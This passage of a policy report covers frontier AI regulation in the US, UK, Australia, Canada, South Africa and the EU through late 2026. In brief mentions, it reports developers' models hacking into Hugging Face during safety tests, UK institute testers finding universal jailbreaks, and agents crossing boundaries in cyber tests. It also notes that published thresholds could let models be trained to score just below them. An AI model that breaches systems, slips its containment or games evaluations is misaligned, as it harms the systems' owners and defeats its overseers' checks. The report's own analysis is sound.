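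Critics of different politics objected to the lack of criteria. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that Trump's officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed. In remarks reprinted by PYMNTS, he called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve. Khan somewhat understates what the government had. CAISI had experienced testers and had worked with Anthropic for nearly two years, and Anthropic says the government spent weeks testing Fable 5 before its launch. His criticism of the decisions that followed the tests is more convincing, because officials never explained what result would have kept a model off the market.

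The Cato Institute (2026) made a similar point on July 17 from a libertarian position. It argued that the administration might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, though not formally, with obscure and apparently arbitrary standards. The FDA approves medicines, and drug companies at least know which trials it wants to see. Cato objects more fundamentally to any official veto over releases, which it expects to lead to political favoritism and rules that suit large companies.

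Londoño's warning about Anthropic looked prescient by then, although the commerce secretary, not the NSA director, had acted, using export law. The evidence is mixed on whether the government was punishing Anthropic. It sent Anthropic a threatening letter and OpenAI only a request. But Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, so officials could not have asked Anthropic to delay its launch. They also restricted OpenAI, with which they had no comparable quarrel, and lifted the controls on Anthropic fairly quickly. The security concern was probably real, and the government's bad relationship with Anthropic may have made the response harsher.

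Sacks thought the government had gone too far with both companies. In late June he wrote that Trump had declared a "pro-innovation" strategy for winning the AI race a year earlier, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He had argued in May that a voluntary order might turn into a licensing system. Lutnick's directive did require a license, but Lutnick based it on a 2018 law and could have issued it even if Trump had never signed the order.

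Anthropic said on June 12 that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On June 30 it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would also suit Anthropic commercially, because its competitors would have to follow them too. But the June events had changed the usual positions so much that a developer was asking for binding rules while the administration was insisting that it had none.

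### The August framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials briefed companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended.

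Trump had told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details shortly before the briefing, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Anthropic had discussed a formal policy with officials in June, so the companies may have contributed ideas without seeing the result.

The White House decided to show the framework only to companies that took part. That leaves the order itself as the best public guide to how the testing works:

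1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure the model's cyber abilities with classified tests, and the NSA director decides whether it crosses the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early and use it to strengthen their defenses.
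5. The developer decides when to release the model more widely.

Semafor expected the framework to follow the reviews already taking place, such as the work on GPT-5.6. On July 21, Google said it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. The order contains no penalty for a developer that skips all five steps.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber tests secret. A published list would help developers train their models to score just below the threshold, and could show attackers which abilities worry the NSA most. The order already let agencies classify the tests, so the government could have kept them secret while publishing the timetable, the rules for choosing partners and the steps a company should take if it disagrees with a result.

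Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026) objected on August 10 that the public would not learn which companies took part, what criteria officials used or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the secrecy also left American allies uncertain.

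Smaller developers complained that a company officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who got a head start, since the trusted partners receive powerful models before their competitors do.

The secrecy also came at an awkward time. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar breaches by its models. Meta reported one in early August. These breaches happened during the developers' own safety tests, before release. The framework might not have prevented them even if every company had joined, because the June order covers access to finished models and sets no rules for containing models during testing.

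As of September 10, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials can change an unpublished framework more easily than any other instrument the US government has used for AI. They could shorten the access period, raise the threshold or stop testing, and nobody outside the participating companies would be able to compare the new text with the old one.

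## United Kingdom: the promised law on frontier models and the renamed safety institute

Britain opened the first government institute for testing frontier models in November 2023, and developers have voluntarily let it test their models ever since. Labour promised in 2024 to make part of that arrangement a legal duty, but by early December 2026 the government had not published a bill.

### Five principles and a duty held in reserve

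In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers did not propose an AI law or a new regulator. They asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness;
- transparency and explainability;
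- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no statutory force. Ministers argued that rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to later advances. As a fallback, they expected to legislate after a trial period so that regulators would have to take the principles into account.

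Even that duty would have bound regulators, not AI companies. A medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but no British regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model before someone put it to a particular use. The government conceded in February 2024 that the developers of the most capable systems would probably need binding rules once officials understood the risks better. It had not introduced the duty on regulators when Sunak lost the general election in July.

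### The bill nobody published

Labour's manifesto for that election promised binding regulation for the few companies building the most powerful models. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* contrasts this pledge with what followed. In the King's Speech of July 17, 2024, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Their list of about 40 bills did not include one on AI.

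Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that November that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that leading developers needed a legally binding element, Tech Monitor reported. He said the bill would come in that parliamentary session. It would also move the institute out of his department and make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

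The other details come mostly from unnamed sources. The Guardian described a short, narrow bill that would have required companies to hand over their models to UK AISI for testing. The public never learned which models the bill would cover, what the penalty for refusing would be, or whether the institute could block a release after a bad test result. Without the power to block releases, the law would have been closer to Biden's reporting duty than to India's permission clause, although British officials would have run the tests.

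In February 2025 Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June the paper reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session. His plan combined a fairly simple testing duty with copyright, the most bitterly disputed issue in British AI policy.

A parliamentarian writing in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* asked in Parliament when the government would consult on regulating frontier AI. The department replied with a general statement about "fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI" and gave no date.

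The next King's Speech, on May 13, 2026, covered cybersecurity, health data, digital IDs and facial recognition but included no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). Soon afterwards, an MP asked a minister whether voluntary commitments were enough. The minister cited existing rules on how people use AI, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and the work of UK AISI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Of these, only the institute's tests address dangerous capabilities before release, and that testing was the voluntary arrangement the MP had questioned.

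Kyle had therefore missed his timetable, but the government did not announce that it had abandoned the bill. British ministers could let their promise lapse without publishing anything or giving reasons, whereas Trump had to sign a document to revoke Biden's order and India's ministry had to issue a second advisory.

### The copyright retreat

The government did publish its copyright proposal, so its retreat from it is easier to trace. In December 2024 it opened a consultation on how AI companies could use copyrighted works to train models. It preferred a copyright exception that would let companies train on works they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out.

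More than 11,000 people and organizations responded. Of those who answered the online survey, 88 percent wanted companies to get a license in every case, and 3 percent backed the government's option. Musicians, writers and other rights holders had campaigned for people to respond, so these figures do not measure public opinion. But they showed ministers that almost no one who cared enough to answer supported the plan.

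During House of Lords debates on a data bill in 2025, peers led by Beeban Kidron, a film director, repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. The government resisted, but the final Act required it to report on copyright and AI. In that report, published in March 2026, ministers said they no longer had a preferred option.

They did not choose a replacement. A later response to a Lords committee did little to advance the March position, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The response promised a consultation on digital replicas of people, a taskforce on labeling AI-generated content, and a review of creators' control over the use of their work online. Existing copyright law stayed in force throughout, so developers did not get the proposed exemption and creators gained no new rights.

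### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, during the Munich Security Conference. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the change to January, but the government announced it in February. Four months later, the United States renamed its own institute CAISI.

The government said that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Most of its other work continued.

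| Subject | Before February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Tested | Tested, with more emphasis |
| Loss of human control over AI | Studied | Studied |
| Bias | Part of the remit | Dropped |
| Effects on users, such as persuasion | Studied | Studied |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | New team with the Home Office |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

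Kyle called the change a logical next step and said that the institute's work would not change, which was largely true for frontier safety. City AM quotes him as also warning in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", so he evidently did not intend the new name to dismiss that risk.

The loss of the work on bias mattered more than he implied. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that many laws might apply to AI but nobody coordinated the regulators. The committee heard evidence about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. It complained that developers could pass liability to the organizations using their systems. Equality and data-protection regulators can act against some of these uses, but the government's main testing body no longer focuses on finding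 bias in models before they are used.

The new name also suited Britain's relations with the United States. Trump had just demanded AI free from "engineered social agendas", and days before the announcement Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The government did not give relations with Washington as a reason for the change, but the timing makes that motive plausible. However, the institute already spent much of its effort on threats from weapons and cyberattacks, so it had some reason to call itself a security body anyway.

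### What the institute does without a statute

UK AISI is part of the government and has no separate legal existence, so ministers can change its name, remit or department without a vote, as they did with its name in 2025. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published a warning to the prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, on the institute's website. In late November the site still described the institute as a research organization within the science department, although the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had by then moved to the Cabinet Office.

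The institute has done serious work despite its weak legal position. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. Its testers had also found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, though some newer safeguards took them hours to break instead of minutes. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

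By August, the institute had also documented AI agents crossing boundaries during cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In their November letter, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations". They said there was no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

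The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, and ministers have continued to fund it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The office did not say how much of this would go to the institute.

### Five weeks without Anthropic's newest model

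In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the release raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

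Early reports presented this as Anthropic's choice. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until US officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that the White House did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

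Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of US organizations, and said it was working with the US government to include more partners quickly. It declined to comment to Politico, so outsiders do not know whether it objected privately.

On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. He told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that ministers had worked on this for weeks with developers and the US government, including at a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. He said the institute was now evaluating the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", which is a Google model. The White House's reported request had concerned Anthropic and OpenAI, and the statement did not name a model from either company.

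Narayan acknowledged that the deal might not last. He told Bloomberg that a country dependent on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In early December the government said, in answer to a written question, that UK AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*).

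The bill Kyle described might not have prevented the gap. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, so a duty that applied when a company released a model in Britain would not have covered it. A broader duty on any developer doing business in Britain would have given Anthropic a legal reason to resist the request, or at least to ask Washington for an exception. But it would also have left the company facing conflicting demands from two governments, and the American government had banned foreigners from using the company's models three months earlier.

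### Pressure for a law in late 2026

Ministers neither committed to legislation nor ruled it out during the autumn. In August Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at compulsory testing if regulation proved the right "mechanism and lever", according to ITPro's *Reports*. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before.

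The government refused to support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but it was still exploring narrower national-security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

In October, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". He compared the present with the factories of the 1830s. Earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The comparison is a good argument for funding experts but a weaker one for going without a law. Parliament created the factory inspectors by statute and gave them the right to enter mills, whereas UK AISI has the expertise but no right of entry.

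Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar criticism in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised the institute's work but said that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. It listed ten gaps in Britain's safety framework, including no statutory powers over access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. It called for targeted laws and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

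By then, the closest thing to a frontier AI law was an amendment the government proposed on October 19 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under an Act.

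In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the clause went much further. In her reading, if an energy company used an AI model, the government could treat the developer as a critical supplier, inspect it, require it to test the model and penalize a refusal. She complained that ministers had introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage, leaving Parliament about one day to examine them. How far the clause reaches will depend largely on secondary legislation. Even on Smith's reading, the powers would depend on a model's use in an essential service and would not cover every frontier model before release.

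On November 30, Burnham called for an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but he did not announce an AI bill. His four "guardrails" include independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents, both of which Byrne's committee wanted in domestic law. Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws" and noted that ministers had refused a few weeks earlier to commit to a bill or a regulator.

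Days later, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He told the BBC that a law passed by Britain alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

### Why ministers held back

The claim that Britain delayed the bill to please Trump rests mainly on the unnamed Labour sources of February 2025. Ministers did not say so at the time, but their later statements make it more believable, because both Narayan and Reynolds have described Britain's dependence on foreign developers as a constraint. American policy had changed by then, however. In early 2025, staying in line with Washington meant avoiding rules Trump disliked, but by autumn 2026 his own officials were reviewing models and had briefly decided which ones British testers could see.

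Reynolds's warning has some support. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. The EU has a law on general-purpose models and Britain does not, so the four-point difference is a rough estimate of how many more releases such a law might delay or prevent. A simple testing duty would probably have a smaller effect, since other EU digital rules can also delay launches.

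Ministers were open about their economic motive, which was to get AI companies to invest in Britain and British businesses to adopt their products. The Guardian's sources said ministers feared that regulation would make the country less attractive. A duty on a handful of mostly American developers would have cost ordinary British companies almost nothing directly. The fear makes sense only if those developers would have responded by investing elsewhere or launching late, so it largely reflects the same dependence on American companies.

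Copyright explains the June 2025 delay better than it explains the other delays. A government source told the Guardian that the larger bill could be used to resolve the copyright dispute. But ministers had already postponed the short bill by then, and in March 2026 they gave up their preferred copyright policy, which left little reason to keep AI and copyright in the same bill. They could have put a testing duty in the King's Speech two months later.

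Ministers of both parties have also worried that a law would quickly become outdated. This concern appeared in the 2023 white paper, well before Trump's return, and the pace of AI development since then has made it more reasonable. It is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into an Act, but less persuasive against a short law that gives UK AISI a right of access and leaves the details to secondary legislation. The government drafted its cyber amendment in roughly this way.

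*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, gave a different reason for caution. The institute argued that a frontier bill would be justified only alongside more money for existing regulators and a plan for other gaps in the law. That argument would have supported taking broader action. Ministers increased spending on testing and cyber defense but left the testing voluntary.

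## Australia, Canada and South Africa: proposals that were dropped

British ministers never published their frontier AI bill, but Australia, Canada and South Africa published detailed proposals. Australia's government then decided against its plan for ten mandatory rules. Canada's bill died when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, and South Africa's minister withdrew a draft policy because it cited research that did not exist.

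### Australia's ten guardrails

In January 2024, after a public consultation, the Australian government reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm from AI. It proposed mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings on September 5, a date that Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs submission* confirms. Developers and the organizations using their systems would have to:

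1. set up and publish a process for who is accountable;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality of their data;
4. test models before use and monitor them afterwards;
5. keep humans able to intervene;
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI;
7. let people challenge decisions that affect them;
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
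10. undergo assessments to show that they comply.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) explained why officials wanted these rules. Australia had few laws about how companies build AI, and the consultations had shown that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks. The department also argued on economic grounds that Australians' distrust of AI was slowing its adoption.

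The department proposed deciding which settings were high-risk by looking at possible harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to particular groups, and to society as a whole. It also proposed a separate definition for general-purpose models, since nobody can list all their uses in advance. The proposals could therefore have made pre-release testing of frontier models a legal duty. The government had not chosen a legal route, and asked whether it should amend existing laws, pass a framework law that would change several others, or write a single AI Act.

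The department issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day. *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* (Newcomb, Horder and colleagues, 2024) called its guardrails very similar to the proposed mandatory ones. The main difference was the tenth guardrail, which asked organizations to consult the people their systems affect instead of proving compliance. The department encouraged businesses to adopt the standard immediately so that they could develop the practices a future law would require.

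### What industry and the Productivity Commission argued

Parts of the technology industry wanted the rules. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), a trade body, welcomed the proposal and urged the government to put the guardrails in place before the next election (AIIA (2024)). It had taken part in the government's expert group, so it was partly endorsing its own work. A month later, AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) still supported clear, risk-based rules, provided they were flexible enough for the industry to grow. AusPayNet's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* records general support from the payments industry.

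There was still no bill when Australia held its election in May 2025. Labor won, but Ed Husic, the industry minister who had proposed the guardrails, lost his place in the cabinet, and Tim Ayres replaced him.

In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails. It wanted the government to finish reviewing existing laws for gaps first, and to write AI-specific rules only where general laws could not deal with the harm. The commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and warned that poorly designed regulation could reduce that gain.

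The commission was right that a government should know what its laws already cover before adding to them. Its estimate is less useful for judging the guardrails, because it measures what Australia might gain from AI, not what the rules would have cost. The department and the commission disagreed mostly about how regulation would affect adoption. The department expected it to make people trust AI enough to use it, while the commission feared it would make businesses slower to try it. Neither had much evidence specific to these ten rules.

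### Existing law instead

In October 2025 the government's National AI Centre replaced the voluntary standard and its ten guardrails with the Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six practices. These are deciding who is accountable, planning for the system's effects, managing risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring the system, and maintaining human control. Much of the old content remained, but businesses that had organized their compliance around the guardrails had to match them to the new list.

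The government abandoned the mandatory version on December 2, when it published the National AI Plan. In the plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described Australia's "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" as the basis for dealing with AI. Fifteen months earlier, the same department had reported that the regulatory system was not fit to deal with AI. Parliament had not passed a general AI law in between, though the government had reviewed some existing laws. The Treasury, for example, found that consumer law protects buyers of AI products as well as it protects other buyers.

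That finding supports relying on existing law to deal with faulty products, but not with the problem the guardrails addressed. Most consumer and discrimination law gives people a remedy after a company has harmed them. The 2024 proposal would have required developers to look for dangers beforehand, and the plan dropped that duty without replacing it.

Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the plan "a major reversal". Weatherall had served on the expert group that advised the government on the guardrails. But the three academics accepted that avoiding large legal changes made sense given the plan's main goal, which IAPP describes as making Australia more attractive for AI investment. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the law firm MinterEllison likewise thought the light-touch approach was meant to speed up investment, but warned companies that they would still have to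 work through a patchwork of privacy, consumer, copyright, workplace and online safety laws.

The Australian Government (2026) repeated its position in April, in its response to a Senate inquiry that had recommended an economy-wide AI law. By then it had also dropped a plan for a permanent advisory body of AI experts, according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026).

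### The Australian AI Safety Institute

Ministers had announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. They gave it A$29.9 million and planned to open it in early 2026, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). The institute studies what AI models can do and the harm people experience when others use them. Its work includes testing models, publishing research and advising regulators on whether AI companies are following Australian law. The plan mentions no power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so the institute depends on developers' cooperation, as UK AISI does.

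It was still recruiting in March 2026. In a later statement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Australian Government ministers said it had begun testing frontier systems and had finished a project on the risks of several AI agents interacting. They also promised a "Digital Duty of Care", a law that would make AI companies design their products for safety and deal with potential harm in advance. This comes close to the idea behind the guardrails, but the statement does not mention pre-release testing. How much of the 2024 proposal returns will depend on the text of the law.

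### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act on June 16, 2022, as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law for businesses. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce risks, monitor their safeguards, publish a plain-language description of each system and report serious harm. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using or offering a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The maximum fine for the worst offenses would have been C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

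The power to stop a system went further than anything in Biden's executive order. But the original bill left the government to define "high-impact" later by regulation, and critics complained that Parliament could not know what it was voting for. They also objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would enforce the law.

On November 28, 2023, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee amendments that answered part of this criticism. They listed the uses that would count as high-impact, such as hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose systems. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Canadian officials drew on Canadian human rights law to write the list, with a focus on discrimination and biased output. In its own proposal, the department summarized the Canadian and EU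 lists and asked for views on whether the same uses should count as high-risk in Australia.

The committee never reached the AI part of the bill because it was still arguing over the privacy provisions at the end of 2024. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all government bills that had not passed. The House of Commons could have agreed to revive the bill in the next session, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election on March 23, the day before Parliament was due to return. Parliament was dissolved for the election, which removed that option.

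Trudeau closed the session because of a crisis in his party, not because of AI. That crisis explains only part of the bill's failure. Ministers had two and a half years to pass it, but they lost much of that time because they tied it to a privacy law and left gaps they later had to fill.

### The code that outlived the bill

Champagne expected the bill to take years, so on September 27, 2023 he launched a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI systems. The code was meant to guide companies until the Act came into force. Signatories promise to work toward safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, reliability and accountability. Developers also agree to use red-teaming, and those with publicly available systems should arrange outside audits before release.

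Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, was among the first to sign, along with BlackBerry and the telephone company Telus. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, publicly refused, saying Canada needed more builders, not more referees.

The code had no expiry date, so the end of the bill did not affect it. In March 2025 the government announced more signatories to the code and published a guide to help companies follow it. The companies' promises stayed the same, but a company that ignored them no longer had to expect a law requiring similar steps. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, did not depend on the bill either.

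Carney won the election in April 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. In June Solomon said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and concentrate on economic benefits. He did not intend to bring back the old bill in full, but promised to protect people's data and privacy. He argued that strict Canadian rules would be hard to sustain while the United States and China showed little interest in limits.

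Parliament is still interested in AI. On December 1, 2026, Legree (2026) reported in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* that a permanent committee on AI had cross-party support from members who were already dealing with many separate studies of the technology.

### South Africa's invented references

South Africa had been working on a national AI policy since 2020. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the draft that the cabinet approved for public comment in March and April 2026 made existing regulators responsible for AI in their own sectors instead of creating a single AI regulator. Its five themes were skills, responsible governance, ethical and inclusive AI, cultural preservation, and keeping people at the center of how organizations use AI. The policy would not have bound companies directly, because regulators would first have had to turn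 it into rules.

The communications department published the draft in the official gazette on April 10, with comments due by June 10. On April 24 the organization Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with it. The next day the news site News24 reported that some of the references were fictitious, and quoted experts who thought an AI system had probably invented them. At least six of the 67 sources did not exist, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

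Malatsi withdrew the draft on April 26. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for the staff responsible.

The formal withdrawal took longer. The government announced at a briefing on June 5 that the cabinet had approved it, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The article dates the draft's publication to March, but the withdrawal notice gives April 10. The notice appeared in the gazette on June 12, according to ITWeb (2026), so the draft officially stayed open for comment until the deadline passed, more than six weeks after the minister had disowned it.

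On May 26 Malatsi and his officials gave their explanations to a parliamentary committee. The department had suspended two officials, who acknowledged that they or their colleagues had used ChatGPT, without disclosing it, while editing the document. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, also traced the references to a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish, but she would not confirm that the fictitious sources had come from it because the investigation was still open. Neither explanation accounts for why no one else who handled the draft checked its sources. Malatsi accepted that his department had "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its title from his admission in September that the department had not examined the bibliography.

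### A drafting failure that reopened the policy

No company or political party appears to have forced the withdrawal over objections to the draft's contents. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reported that Malatsi told the committee much of the substance "had not been widely contested" before the news broke. That is weak evidence of support, because the public had had only 16 days of a two-month comment period to read the draft. But Malatsi withdrew it the day after News24's story, which leaves little doubt that the story prompted the withdrawal.

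Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts, led by the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, to find real sources and also to recommend which policies to revise, expand or remove. The department will still write the new draft. When MPs asked whether the government had the skills to lead policy on AI, Malatsi said it did not.

In May, officials planned to send a revised draft to the cabinet by November and publish it in January 2027 (Dludla, 2026, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*). By late October, the cabinet date had slipped to March 2027, with public comment to follow (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The invented footnotes will therefore have delayed the policy by about a year. In November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them (TechCentral, 2026,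 *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*). By then, the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

### A decision, a lapse and an error

| | Australia | Canada | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the proposal ended | The government decided to rely on existing law | Parliament was prorogued before a final vote | The minister withdrew a draft with invented sources |
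| Official reason | Existing laws are a strong enough base | None related to AI | Damaged credibility |
| AI guidance that remained | Six voluntary practices | The voluntary code of 2023 | A general policy framework from 2024 |
| Examples of binding law that remained | Consumer, privacy and online safety law | Privacy and human rights law; Quebec's rules on automated decisions | Data protection law, including limits on fully automated decisions |

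Of the three governments, Australia's gave companies the clearest answer. It published its reasons and new guidance, and companies could stop preparing for the compliance assessments. But the decision was only a policy, and ministers soon promised a different law on AI companies' duties.

Canadian companies had less guidance, because the proposal lapsed and the government did not have to say whether the duties for general-purpose systems were too strict, too vague or too late. A company that had prepared for the Act could keep following the code, but had to guess from Solomon's speeches which parts of the Act might return.

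Companies in South Africa have good reason to expect a similar policy again, since the government still wants one and has not rejected the old draft's main ideas. For now, they have less guidance than companies in Australia and Canada. The delay probably matters most to businesses that use AI in regulated fields such as banking and health care, because the draft would have directed their regulators to develop rules.

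The Australian and Canadian proposals mattered more to frontier developers than the South African one. Australia's would have legally required testing, and Canada's would have let a minister take a dangerous system off the market. After both failed, the two countries' safety institutes could still ask to examine a model, but the developer could refuse.

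## European Union and US states: whether laws proved harder to reverse

Governments can easily drop advisories, orders and draft bills, so many people conclude that safety rules belong in statutes. The European Union and several US states have enacted AI laws since 2024, and legislators have already postponed or rewritten some of them. In July 2026 the EU delayed its rules on high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months. Colorado replaced its AI act about seven weeks before it was due to start. But the EU's duties on the most capable models and California's frontier law both started on time and remain in force.

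### The liability proposal the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must pass them. Until they do, the Commission can withdraw a proposal without a vote.

The European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. The directive would have let courts order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system. It would also have let them presume that a company's breach of a relevant duty caused the harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

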